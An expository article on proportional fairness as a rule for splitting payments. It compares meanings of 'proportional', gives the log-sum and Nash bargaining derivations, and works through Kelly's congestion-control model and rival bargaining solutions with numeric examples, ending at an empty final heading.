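# Proportional fairness as a rule for splitting payments among unequal contributors

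## The problem of splitting a payment, and three meanings of "proportional"

A division among several parties is proportionally fair if switching to any other feasible division would change their payoffs by percentages that sum to zero or less. The term comes from the engineering of communication networks, where many users compete for limited capacity. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) showed that two classes of algorithm for adjusting transmission rates are stable around an optimum that this criterion characterises. The criterion also applies to splitting money that people have earned together at different costs, where it gives the same division as the Nash bargaining solution, an older result from bargaining theory.

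*Inequality and the Allocation of Collective Goods* (Cox and Stoddard, 2023) uses two everyday examples to show how people disagree about splitting a payment. When a sales manager divides a bonus pool, the top seller expects the largest bonus, while some colleagues think equal bonuses are fair and others want bonuses based on hours worked. When café staff divide a tip jar at closing time, those who serve customers may expect more than those who don't.

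### Costs, fallbacks and the surplus

In its simplest form, the problem involves a fixed budget and several contributors. Each contributor has a measured contribution, a cost of making it, and an amount they could earn without the others.

A contributor's *net payoff* is what the payment is worth to them minus their cost of contributing. Someone who receives 40 after putting in time and materials worth 30 has a net payoff of 10. Their *fallback payoff* is the net payoff they would get if the group reached no agreement, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Anyone free to stay at home has a fallback payoff of at least zero, since they can choose not to work if working alone would lose them money.

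The *surplus* is the money left after every contributor's cost and fallback payoff have been covered. Baland, Dagnelie and Ray, who study joint projects with voluntary inputs, instead define it as the sum of net payoffs (output received minus effort cost), without subtracting what people could get elsewhere.

The *feasible set* contains every division that the budget allows. A feasible division is *Pareto efficient* when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If the budget is a fixed sum and everybody prefers more money to less, any division that pays out the whole sum is Pareto efficient, even one that gives everything to a single person. Efficiency therefore requires paying out the whole sum but doesn't determine who should get it.

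One example will serve for comparing rules. Three contributors, A, B and C, share a budget of 120.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted output | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of contributing | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Earnings if working alone, at the same cost | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Fallback payoff | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Working alone, A would make a net 15. B would spend 30 to earn 10, and C would spend 20 to earn 10, so neither would work alone and both have a fallback payoff of zero. The costs total 60, which leaves 60 for net payoffs. A needs 15 of that to do as well as alone, so the surplus is 45. (On Baland and colleagues' definition it would be 60.) To match these fallbacks, A must be paid at least 25, B at least 30 and C at least 20.

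The rows of the table rank the three people differently. A supplies the most output at the lowest cost, while B has the highest cost and only the middle share of output. A rule based on one row therefore splits the payment differently from a rule based on another, and several such rules are called "proportional".

### Shares in proportion to a claim

The oldest of these uses is Aristotle's, and writers on fairness often call it the equity principle. In *Of what is just in distribution and its rule of geometrical proportion*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes a distribution between two people as just when their shares are in the same ratio as their claims, so that someone with twice the claim gets twice the amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) writes this as X/Y = X′/Y′, where X and Y are the amounts of the relevant quality that two people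 possess and X′ and Y′ are the amounts of the good due to them. People with equal claims therefore get equal shares.

The formula does not specify which quality should determine the shares. Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees distribution should follow merit of some kind, but democrats take free birth as the standard, oligarchs take wealth, and others take noble birth or virtue. Likewise, A would get 60 of the 120 if shares were proportional to output, 20 if they were proportional to cost, and about 67 if they were proportional to solo earnings. All three splits are proportional in Aristotle's sense.

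In *Fair Distribution*, the economist Moulin advises against taking the word "proportion" too literally in Aristotle's maxim, which he values for directing attention to the similarities and differences that matter. He sorts these under four principles, using an old story about four children, one of whom will get a flute. The child with the fewest toys has a claim based on compensation, the child who cleaned and repaired the flute has one based on reward, the child whose father owns it has one based on prior rights, and the child who plays best has one based on fitness. Paying contributors is mostly a matter of reward, but compensation also matters whenever someone's costs are high through no choice of their own.

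Experimental evidence suggests that people consider more than output when judging how to split a payment. Cox and Stoddard had groups of four put tokens into a common pot, whose value an outside allocator then divided among them. In some groups, some members started with 15 tokens and others with 5. In other groups, everyone started with 10, but some members' tokens produced three times as much as others'. The allocators' decisions often matched a rule that pays members in proportion to the percentage of their endowment they gave. Under that rule, a member who gives all 5 tokens receives the same payment as one who gives all 15.

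### Proportional division

In mathematics and computer science, a division is usually called "proportional" if it gives everyone a minimum share. Segal-Halevi, Nitzan and colleagues (2017), in *Fair and Square*, trace the idea to the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, who worked in the 1940s on dividing a "cake" whose parts different people value differently. Each of n people should get a piece that they value at 1/n of the whole or more. The textbook form, as in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025), is uᵢ(πᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(M)/n, where M is everything to be divided, πᵢ is person i's part, and uᵢ measures how much person i values something.

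Two heirs with different tastes can each believe they got more than half from such a division. But each of the n participants is entitled to 1/n, regardless of effort, cost or contribution.

Contributors all value a sum of money the same way, so proportional division of cash is the equal split. If three of them share 120, each must receive at least 40, and three payments of 40 use up the budget. MacTutor's *Knaster*, a page on the history of fair division, starts with three children who can take a third each when they inherit money to share equally, but who face a harder problem when they inherit a house.

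Measuring value after costs makes matters worse. If B received the whole budget, B's net payoff would be 90. B would need a payment of 60 to net a third of that, or 30. The same calculation gives 46.7 for A and 53.3 for C, so the three payments would total 160, but the budget is 120. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) warns that when a whole is worth more to people than the sum of its parts, a proportional division may often be impossible. Here the whole is worth more because each person's cost is subtracted only once, however large the payment.

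In *Fair Division by Contribution*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that proportional division ignores what people produce. They imagine a funding agency with 200,000 dollars and five research proposals, each able to use up to 100,000 dollars. The proposals yield 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of social value per dollar. They write that proportionality would give each proposal 40,000 dollars, for a total value of 764,000 units, while fully funding the best two would yield 1,310,000.

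Their formal definition is more lenient than that. No proposal can use more than half the budget, so 20,000 dollars is enough to give any proposal a fifth of the value it would get from the whole budget. Once all five have that much, half the money is still free to go wherever it does most good. The equal split in this case comes from envy-freeness, the separate condition that nobody should prefer another's share to their own. The objection still holds, though, because the minimum is the same 20,000 dollars for the most productive proposal and the least.

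### Proportional fairness

In proportional fairness, "proportional" describes changes in payoffs. A gain or loss is measured as a percentage of the payoff a person already has, so 5 more is a 50% gain for someone with 10 and a 5% gain for someone with 100. The rule has no fixed entitlement of 1/n, and it has no measure of merit unless someone adds one by giving contributors unequal weights. Output, cost and outside options affect the split only by changing payoffs or what is feasible.

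Moulin's example shows all three meanings side by side. Teresa, a pianist, used to earn $50,000 a year, and David, a violinist, earned $100,000. They now play as a duo, and their net revenue in the first year is $210,000.

| Reading of "proportional" | Teresa | David |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in proportion to former pay | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Proportional division (at least 1/n each) | 105,000 | 105,000 |
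| Proportional fairness, counting the lost salaries as costs | 80,000 | 130,000 |

Moulin derives the same three divisions under other names, and treats each as plausible under a different view of how the duo produces its revenue. The percentage test distinguishes between them. If Teresa gets 70,000 and David gets 140,000, she is 20,000 ahead of her old salary and he is 40,000 ahead of his. Moving 1,000 from David to Teresa would raise her gain by 5% and cut his by 2.5%. The sum of these changes is positive, so the division fails the test. If she gets 80,000 and he gets 130,000, both are 30,000 ahead, so the percentages cancel and the division passes.

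If a contract promised the pair a "proportional" split, 35,000 dollars a year of David's income would depend on which meaning of the word applied. Such a contract could also break up the duo. If the revenue had been 190,000 dollars, proportional division would have paid David 95,000, less than he earned in the orchestra, so he would have had good reason to go back.

Confusing the terms also leads people to defend one rule with arguments for another. An organiser who pays by output share might cite the literature on proportional fairness, for example, even though the payments may well fail that criterion. In the three-person example, B would receive 36 in proportion to output, 40 under proportional division, and 45 or 50 under proportional fairness, depending on whether A's fallback payoff enters the calculation. After B's cost of 30, the net payoff ranges from 6 to 20.

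### What a splitting rule should do

Payments should cover each contributor's costs, since few people would accept a rule that left someone out of pocket. Keeping everyone in the group can take more than that. For example, A's cost is 10, but A will stay only for 25 or more. Economists use the term "individual rationality" for the requirement that everyone be paid enough to stay. Moulin justifies it by arguing that nobody should be penalized for joining a cooperative venture.

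Most people also want a rule to reward contribution, which requires telling the contributions apart. Moulin points out that this is easy only when one person's work doesn't affect another's productivity. People who fish in the same lake do affect each other's productivity, and the duo may too, so the contributions of their two instruments may be inseparable. Giving percentages of accepted output for A, B and C assumes that their contributions have already been separated.

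Treating like cases alike sounds less demanding, and hardly anyone disputes it as a formal principle, but applying it requires choosing what counts as alike. B and C, for example, would earn the same alone and have the same fallback payoff, but B's cost and output are both 50% higher than C's.

Contributors may also misreport the information a rule uses. A group can often count output, but only the contributor may know the cost or the outside offer. If Teresa had claimed an old salary of 60,000 instead of 50,000, splitting in proportion to former pay would have given her 78,750 instead of 70,000. In a *truthful mechanism*, no participant can gain by misreporting. This is a stronger property than protecting honest participants. Segal-Halevi and colleagues' procedures for dividing land guarantee an honest bidder a certain fraction of the value whatever the others do, but a bidder who knows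 the others' valuations may still gain by bidding low.

There may be no rule that satisfies all of these requirements at once. In *An Application of the Shapley Value to Fair Division with Money* (1992), Moulin considered four requirements, including individual rationality, for dividing goods among people who can compensate one another in cash. He found little compatibility between the four when the division also had to be efficient, although one rule can satisfy them all if the goods are close enough substitutes for everyone.

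## What proportional fairness requires and how it is computed

A single small transfer was enough to show that one of the duo's divisions fails the percentage test. To pass, a division must survive comparison with every other feasible division, including very different ones. Suppose a division gives n people the payoffs u₁∗, …, uₙ∗, all of them positive. It is proportionally fair if

Σᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ∗)/uᵢ∗ ≤ 0

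for every feasible division, where uᵢ is person i's payoff under that other division and Σᵢ means adding up over all n people. Each term is one person's percentage change, written as a fraction. The condition Σᵢ uᵢ/uᵢ∗ ≤ n is equivalent and often quicker to check. Le Boudec (2021), in *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, makes positive payoffs part of the definition, since nobody can express a gain as a percentage of zero.

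In the three-person example, paying in proportion to output leaves A, B and C with net payoffs of 50, 6 and 4. This division is not proportionally fair, because moving 1 from A to C would lower A's payoff by 2% and raise C's by 25%. If we ignore A's fallback payoff, net payoffs of 20 each are proportionally fair. Each percentage change is then measured against 20, so the changes can have a positive sum only if the total net payoff rises above 60, which the budget doesn't allow.

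### Why the test finds the largest product

When the set of options is convex, we can find the division that passes this test without checking it against every alternative. It is the one that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, Σᵢ log uᵢ. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the payoffs, it also has the largest product of payoffs.

One half of the proof needs only the fact that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive number t, where log is the natural logarithm. Put t = uᵢ/uᵢ∗ for each person and add up:

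Σᵢ log uᵢ − Σᵢ log uᵢ∗ ≤ Σᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ∗)/uᵢ∗.

If u∗ passes the test, the right-hand side is zero or less, so no other division has a larger sum of logarithms. A division that leaves somebody with zero has a product of zero, so it can't have the largest product either. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015) proved in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* that this half holds for any collection of options.

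The other half starts from a division u∗ that has the largest sum of logarithms and shows that it passes. Here the options must be convex, which means that any blend of two feasible divisions is also feasible. Take any other feasible division u and move a fraction t of the way towards it. Person i's payoff becomes uᵢ∗ + t(uᵢ − uᵢ∗), and convexity guarantees that the new division is feasible. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so at t = 0 the sum of logarithms changes at the rate

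Σᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ∗)/uᵢ∗,

which is the left-hand side of the test. If this were positive, a small enough step towards u would raise the sum of logarithms, and u∗ would not have had the largest sum after all. It is therefore zero or negative for every u. Mathematicians call a requirement on the slope at an optimum a first-order condition, and the percentage test is the first-order condition for maximising Σᵢ log uᵢ.

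Proportional fairness uses the logarithm because it treats equal percentage gains as equal, so going from 10 to 20 adds as much to the sum as going from 100 to 200. Maximising this sum also maximises the product of the payoffs. When payoffs are measured as gains over each person's fallback payoff, this product is the *Nash product*, and the division that maximises it is the Nash bargaining solution, which Nash derived from axioms that don't involve percentages.

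One computes the fair division by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs over the feasible set. Because the logarithm is concave (its slope falls as payoffs rise), if the feasible set is convex, a division that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

### Two links and three flows

Shakkottai and Srikant (2007), in *Network Optimization and Control*, recount that in the 1980s excess traffic on the Internet caused so much data loss that users' effective speeds fell, an episode engineers call congestion collapse. Van Jacobson responded with an algorithm that slows senders down when data goes missing, which became part of TCP, the protocol for sending data reliably between computers. Chiu and Jain proposed that such an algorithm also determines how much capacity each user gets, and studied this for a single link. Kelly and colleagues extended the analysis to networks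 of any shape.

On a single link with no weights, the fair rates are equal. With several links, some flows use more of the network than others. Massoulié and Roberts (2000), in *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic*, work through a chain of links, each with capacity 1. One long flow crosses the whole chain, and each link also carries its own short flow. With two links, if the long flow has rate x, each short flow can have up to 1 − x. The fair x maximises log x + 2 log(1 − x). Setting the slope 1/x − 2/(1 − x) to zero gives x = 1/3.

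| | Long flow | Each short flow | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionally fair rates | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 0.148 |
| Equal rates | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 0.125 |
| Largest total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Going from the fair rates to equal rates raises the long flow's rate by 50% and cuts each short flow's rate by 25%. These changes sum to zero, so the fair rates pass. Going from equal rates to the fair rates cuts the long flow's rate by a third and raises each short flow's rate by a third. These changes sum to +1/3, so equal rates fail. The two sums differ in size because each change is measured relative to a different starting rate.

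Moving from the fair rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 to the allocation with the largest total also gives a sum of zero, since the long flow loses 100% and each short flow gains 50%. The sum is zero for a move from the fair rates to any allocation that fills both links, and negative for a move to any allocation that leaves capacity idle.

Le Boudec runs the test on a longer chain with four links. If its five flows had equal rates, each would get half a link's capacity. Cutting the long flow by a tenth of a link's capacity lowers its rate by 20% and lets each of the four short flows rise by 20%, so the proportional changes sum to +60%. The fair rates are 1/5 of a link's capacity for the long flow and 4/5 for each short one. With L links they are 1/(L + 1) and L/(L + 1), so the long flow's rate shrinks as its route gets longer. Massoulié and Roberts describe this as a penalty on long routes to increase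 total throughput.

### Prices on congested links

No central controller could solve this maximisation for millions of Internet users, and none needs to. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion Control*, an annotated bibliography by Sally Floyd and Jeonghoon Mo, traces the economic part of the idea to Frank Kelly's 1997 paper *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic*. Kelly assumed that each increase in a user's rate adds less benefit than the last. Total benefit is then largest when the network shares capacity by proportional fairness, weighted by what each user chooses to pay. His 1998 paper with Maulloo and Tan added algorithms that reach this division.

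Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, restates the model. Each link j has a price μⱼ, which rises with the traffic on the link. The price need not involve money: it can be the proportion of data packets that the link marks with a congestion signal. User r has a weight wᵣ and sends at rate xᵣ along a fixed route, and the price of the route is the sum of the prices of its links. The user's computer adjusts the rate according to

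dxᵣ/dt = κᵣ (wᵣ − xᵣ × route price),

where κᵣ is a positive number that sets the speed of adjustment. The first term is a steady increase, and the second is a decrease in proportion to the congestion signals that come back. With a weight of 1 and a route price of 4, a user sending at rate 1/2 slows down, because 1 − 2 is negative. At rate 1/4 the two terms cancel. Every user comes to rest where

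xᵣ = wᵣ / route price.

To see why the whole network settles there, Kelly, in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, looks at the function

U = Σᵣ wᵣ log xᵣ − total congestion cost,

where each link's price is the rate at which its congestion cost grows with extra traffic. If user r sends slightly faster, U changes at the rate wᵣ/xᵣ − route price. Multiplying this by xᵣ gives the bracket in the adjustment rule. Each user therefore speeds up exactly when doing so would raise U and slows down when it would lower U. As a result U keeps growing until no user has any reason to change rate, and because U has a single peak, the network ends up at the same rates from any starting point. A user's computer needs to know only its own weight, its own rate and the signals it receives. It needn't know how many links lie on its route or who else is using them.

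Kelly also describes a second algorithm, in which the links adjust their prices and users respond at once by sending at rate wᵣ / route price. If all three users in the two-link network have a weight of 1 and both links start at a price of 1, the long flow sends at 1/2 and each short flow at 1. Each link then faces demand of 1.5 against a capacity of 1, so its price rises. At a price of 2, demand is only 0.75, so the price falls. At 1.5, the long flow sends at 1/3, each short flow sends at 2/3, and both links are exactly full. Economists call this kind of price adjustment tatonnement. The price of 1.5 is a *shadow price*, which means that adding a little capacity to one link would raise the sum of logarithms by about 1.5 times the amount added.

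These prices also explain why the resting point passes the percentage test. With equal weights of 1, dividing a change in rate by xᵣ at the resting point is the same as multiplying it by the route price. The sum of the percentage changes is therefore each link's price times the change in traffic on that link, added up over all links. A link with spare capacity has a price of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. Traffic on a full link can't increase, so its term is zero or negative, and the sum can't be positive.

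The proof assumes that congestion signals arrive instantly, but real signals are delayed, and Kelly warns that strong reactions to late signals can make rates unstable. TCP also settles at rates that are not proportionally fair. In Kelly's model of Jacobson's algorithm, a user's rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the probability of losing a packet and to the round-trip time, which is how long a packet takes to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. With equal round-trip times, the two-link network would settle near 0.41 for the long flow and 0.59 for the short ones. If the long flow's round trip took twice as long, its rate would be about 0.26, below the fair rate of 1/3.

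Massoulié and Roberts raise a different difficulty. The analysis takes the set of flows as fixed, but in reality people start and finish downloads all the time, and a slow transfer stays in the network longer. For the chain of links, they found that proportional fairness did better than max-min fairness (which puts the lowest rates first) when the set of flows was fixed, but worse when transfers arrived at random.

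### Weights

In the weighted version of the test, each person's percentage change counts wᵢ times:

Σᵢ wᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ∗)/uᵢ∗ ≤ 0 for every feasible u.

By the same argument from slopes, the weighted fair division on a convex set maximises Σᵢ wᵢ log uᵢ. A person with a weight of 2 counts like two people with the same payoff. When everyone draws on one fixed total, the payoffs are proportional to the weights.

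That simple proportion no longer holds when people use different resources. If the long flow in the two-link example has a weight of 2 and the short flows keep a weight of 1, the fair x maximises 2 log x + 2 log(1 − x), which gives 1/2. Doubling the long flow's weight raises its rate by only half, from 1/3 to 1/2. Massoulié and Roberts note that a user's rate grows roughly in proportion to their weight only when many users share a link and each has a small part of it.

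The example also shows how strongly the weights affect the result, since giving the long flow a weight of 2 makes equal rates fair. Kelly showed in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* that any allocation in the network model is proportionally fair for some choice of weights. Anyone who can choose the weights after seeing the result can therefore call almost any efficient division proportionally fair. The criterion is meaningful only if the weights are chosen independently of the result, for example through payment for a larger share or an agreement made in advance.

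Users in Kelly's model may also choose their own weights, treating them as the amount they are willing to pay. If each user picks the weight that maximises their benefit after payment, the rates converge to those that maximise total benefit minus congestion cost. This assumes users take the price as given. A user large enough to move the price might gain by bidding differently.

### Proportional fairness in wireless networks

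A mobile phone mast that sends data to one phone at a time has a similar problem. Signal strength varies from phone to phone and moment to moment. *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms* (Kushner and Whiting, 2002) explains that always serving the phone with the fastest current connection makes full use of the channel but neglects users with poor throughput. The paper analyses the scheduler in Qualcomm's High Data Rate system, which deals with this conflict by dividing each phone's current speed by its own recent average and serving the phone with the highest ratio.

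Suppose one phone could receive 2 megabits per second now and has averaged 1, while another could receive 0.3 and has averaged 0.1. Their ratios of current to average rate are 2 and 3, so the slower phone gets the slot. A small increase in a phone's average rate raises the logarithm of that average by roughly the increase divided by the average, so giving the slot to the phone with the highest ratio adds the most to the sum of logarithms. Although the scheduler considers only one slot at a time, the phones' average rates approach a single equilibrium that maximises a sum of logarithms, provided it averages over a long enough period and the channels' statistics are stable, according to *Asymptotic Properties of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms* (2003).

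### When no division passes

A payer can divide cash to the cent, so for practical purposes the options in the three-person example are convex. A proportionally fair division always exists if the set of options is convex, bounded and includes its boundary, and if some division gives everyone a positive payoff. Goods, jobs and time slots often cannot be finely divided, and then the second half of the proof fails because a small step towards another option may not be available.

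Nicosia and colleagues studied people who each own indivisible items and must fit them into a shared capacity. One of their examples can be restated as a machine that is free for 100 hours a week. A has a job that takes 100 hours and another that takes 5, B has one that takes 10, and each person's payoff is the number of hours they use. Only two schedules are Pareto efficient. In the first, A runs the long job and B gets nothing. In the second, A runs the short job alongside B's, for payoffs of 5 and 10. The first is not proportionally fair because B gets zero. The second is not proportionally fair either, because switching to the first would make B lose 100% and A gain 1,900%. The second schedule still maximises the product of the payoffs, at 50 against 0, so a product maximiser can exist when no schedule is proportionally fair.

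Indivisible options don't always cause this problem. If A's shorter job took 50 hours instead of 5, running it alongside B's job would pass the test, because switching to the long job would make A gain 100% and B lose 100%. When options are indivisible, the one with the largest product still has to be tested for proportional fairness.

If a fair division exists, its payoffs are unique, even without convexity. Suppose two divisions u and v are both fair. Then Σᵢ uᵢ/vᵢ ≤ n and Σᵢ vᵢ/uᵢ ≤ n, so the two sums add up to at most 2n. But a positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. Every ratio uᵢ/vᵢ must therefore be 1, so the payoffs are identical.

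A division that maximises the product of payoffs is not always proportionally fair. If two people must share a 60-dollar voucher and a 40-dollar voucher, one each, both possible divisions have a product of 2,400. Neither passes the test, because swapping the vouchers lowers one person's payoff by 33% and raises the other's by 50%. Nicosia and colleagues proved more generally that if people can swap payoffs in every feasible division, a proportionally fair division must give them all the same payoff.

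Taking turns can restore a fair division, because averaging over time makes the set of options convex again. Suppose A runs the 100-hour job in 9 weeks out of every 19, and in the other 10 weeks A's 5-hour job runs alongside B's. A then averages 50 hours a week and B about 5.3. If the long job ran every week, A's average would rise by 100% and B's would fall by 100%. If it never ran, A's would fall by 90% and B's would rise by 90%. The percentage changes sum to zero in both cases, so the rota is proportionally fair. For a single week, a lottery with the same odds would work equally well if both people are willing to judge it by their expected hours.

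## Nash bargaining and the axioms behind the criterion

Lotteries can restore a fair division when options are indivisible, and they are also used in the older theory that leads to the same criterion. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much two people should expect from a chance to cooperate when neither can affect the other without the other's consent. He represented each possible agreement by a pair of numbers, the value each person places on it. On his scale, a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Two people can always agree to draw lots between two bargains, so the set of possible pairs is convex. Nash set the value of no agreement to zero, so his numbers measure gains over the fallback payoff.

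In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so leaving it with Bill would raise the total gain from 17 to 18. But Bill's gain would rise by 17%, to 14, and Jack's would fall by 20%, to 4, which would lower the product to 56. If the two also had money, and the values were amounts of money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5, so that each gained 9.

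### The four axioms

Nash derived the product from four properties that a solution should have, proving that only one solution has them all. He stated three as assumptions and built the fourth, invariance, into his description of utility. His paper deals with two people, but the result holds for any number, so the three-person example can illustrate each property.

*Pareto efficiency*, with a fixed budget, simply requires the group to pay out the whole 120.

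*Symmetry* requires everyone to gain the same amount when people could trade places without changing the set of possible gains. The surplus of 45 could go to anyone, so each person must gain 15, which makes the payments 40, 45 and 35. B supplies more of the output than C, but they count as alike because output doesn't affect which gains are possible. Nash described this axiom as expressing equal bargaining skill.

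*Invariance* means that the units and zero point used to record one person's payoff must not affect what anyone receives. If we counted C's gains in cents, every product would be 100 times as large, and the same division would still have the largest product. The axiom also prevents the solution from depending on how much each person benefits from the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the example of a prize worth one dollar if one person wins it and ten dollars if the other does. Nash's solution is a fifty-fifty lottery, as it would be if the prize were worth a dollar to both.

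*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the group to keep its chosen division when other options are removed. Suppose the client caps B's payment at 45. The division chosen before the cap pays B exactly 45, so it is still available and the group must keep it. Nash argued that people who would agree on a bargain with many options open should be willing to exclude some of the other options in advance.

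### Why only the Nash product satisfies them

Maximising the product of gains satisfies all four axioms. The product rises with each person's gain and treats everyone alike, and changing units or removing other options doesn't change which option maximises it. Nash showed that no other rule satisfies all four.

Take two contributors, D and E, who share 100 and have no costs or outside offers. D pays no tax, but E pays 50% tax on anything above 20. If E receives 40, E keeps 30 and D has 60. The product of these amounts, 1,800, is the largest possible. The proof shows that any solution satisfying the axioms must choose this division. Nash enclosed the options in a square, while Demuynck (2025) uses a triangle in *Bargaining Solutions*.

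The proof first rescales the payoffs, dividing D's by 60 and E's by 30. This moves the division with the largest product to (1, 1) and leaves the fallback at (0, 0). By the invariance axiom, the rule selects the same division before and after rescaling.

In the new units, every feasible point (x, y) has x + y at most 2. Here x − 1 and y − 1 are the fractional changes in the two gains when moving from the division with the largest product to (x, y). Because the feasible set is convex, that division passes the percentage test, so these changes can't have a positive sum.

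All the options therefore fit inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If every point in the triangle were feasible, symmetry would require x = y, because swapping the two people leaves the triangle unchanged. Efficiency would require x + y = 2, so the solution would have to be (1, 1).

The last step is to remove the points of the triangle that are not actually available. In the original units, the triangle would let D have as much as 120, but the real maximum is 100. The point (1, 1) is still feasible after the removal, so by the independence axiom it remains the solution. In the original units, this point gives D 60 and E 30.

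### When proportional fairness is the same thing

Proportional fairness and the Nash bargaining solution give the same split when the feasible set is convex and percentage changes are measured relative to each person's gain over the fallback payoff. In the three-person example, a gain of 15 for each person is proportionally fair because the percentage increases and decreases from any transfer cancel out.

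The same division fails the test if we measure payoffs from zero. The net payoffs are 30, 15 and 15, and moving 1 from A to B lowers A's payoff by 3.3% and raises B's by 6.7%. The division that passes when payoffs are measured from zero is the earlier one of 20 each. Measured as gains over the fallback payoffs, that division gives 5 to A and 20 each to B and C, so moving 1 from B to A would raise A's gain by 20% and lower B's by 5%. Proportional fairness applied without subtracting fallback payoffs is therefore a different rule from Nash's whenever those payoffs are not all zero.

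Without convexity, the axioms can contradict one another. With the 60-dollar and 40-dollar vouchers, for example, symmetry requires equal payoffs, but the only way to equalize them is to throw something away.

### Two rival solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept efficiency, symmetry and invariance but replaced independence with *monotonicity*. This condition requires that nobody end up with less when the feasible set grows but each person's maximum gain stays the same. A person's maximum gain is the most they could gain from any feasible division that leaves nobody below their fallback payoff.

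Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose D and E can each gain at most 100 by taking everything, and that the best compromise, which Nash's solution selects, gives them 75 each. Then a new arrangement becomes available that gives D 100 and E 70. Its product of gains is 7,000, against 5,625 for the old compromise, so Nash's solution selects it and E drops to 70. Yet E's prospects have only improved. By mixing the new arrangement with the one that gives E everything, the two could leave D at 75 and raise E to 77.5.

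The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here both would get about 77. Demuynck's proof that only this solution satisfies the four conditions resembles Nash's, but it starts with a smaller set inside the real one. Demuynck rescales the gains so that each maximum is 1 and calls the solution (x, x). The smaller set is symmetric, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (x, x) and (0, 1), so by symmetry and efficiency its solution is (x, x). The real set contains this one and has the same maximum gains, so by monotonicity nobody can get less than x, and since (x, x) is efficient in the real set, nobody can get more.

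Kalai's *egalitarian solution* (1977) gives up invariance and keeps both independence and monotonicity. It gives everyone the same gain, as large as the options allow. That requires a common unit for different people's payoffs. If we counted D's gains in dollars and E's in cents, giving them equal numbers would leave E with about 99 cents.

| Rule applied to D and E | D's payment | E's payment | E's payment after tax |
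|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 54.5 | 45.5 | 32.7 |
| Egalitarian | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Without the tax, all three rules would pay each person 50. The choice of rule matters only when moving money from one person to another changes the total value received, or when there is a limit on how much someone can receive.

### The dispute over independence

The client's limit on B's payment shows what critics dislike about the independence axiom. Before the limit, each of the three could gain at most 45 and received 15. With the limit, B can gain at most 15 and receives all of it, while A and C still receive 15 of a possible 45. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's solution ignores how much each party sacrifices to reach a compromise. Their solution would cut B's gain to 6.4 and raise A's and C's to 19.3 each.

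The example also shows why many people accept the axiom. B would lose 8.6 because of a limit on payments that B's original payment did not exceed. Whether this seems fair depends on whether one treats a maximum gain as a kind of claim. In bargaining it may well act as one, because someone who has lost the chance of a very good deal has less to hold out for. It is harder to see why losing that chance should make B's work worth less.

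Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, proposes a compromise in which a weaker axiom applies only if everyone has the same maximum gain both before and after the options shrink. If the client capped every gain at 30, the axiom would apply and the division would stay the same. If the client capped only B's gain, B would have a lower maximum than the others, so the axiom would not apply and the division could change.

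Nakamura proved that the weakened axiom, together with standard conditions such as efficiency and invariance, allows a whole family of solutions. Each expresses people's gains as fractions of their maximum gains and takes a weighted product of those fractions, with weights that may depend on the division under consideration. If only equal weights are permitted, the result is Nash's solution. If any weights are permitted and we always apply the least favourable, all the weight falls on the person with the smallest fraction, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many other solutions lie between these two. For example, if each weight may vary only between 48% and 52%, E receives 42.4 in the tax example, compared with 40 under Nash's solution and 45.5 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

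Others defend the full axiom, or do without it. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, treats it as a statement about how negotiations work. If two people's strategies lead them to a certain division, removing divisions they were not going to reach gives neither a reason to change strategy. This defence assumes that the removal doesn't affect the moves open to them. It might do so if, for example, B could no longer credibly demand a large share.

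Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* drops the axiom and derives Nash's solution from a principle of justice named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. The principle rules out a division if another feasible one would be better for everyone once the people in it swapped places. Suppose one division gives two people 78 and 69, and another gives them 72.5 and 80. Swapping places in the second gives them 80 and 72.5, which is better for both, so the principle rules out the first. In a problem that Mariotti constructs, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the first division. He proved that Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies invariance and never picks a division the principle rules out.

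His argument suits an arbitrator who believes that people's payoffs are comparable but can't find out how to compare them. Maximising the product is the only way for such an arbitrator to be sure of satisfying the principle, whatever the true scales are. The argument is weaker when payoffs are sums of money that everyone agrees to compare directly, because the egalitarian solution then also satisfies the principle. The principle doesn't favour equality either. In Mariotti's problem, Nash's solution gives the two people 62.5 and 100, so the worse-off person gets less than the 69 offered by the division that the principle rules out.

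### What remains without symmetry

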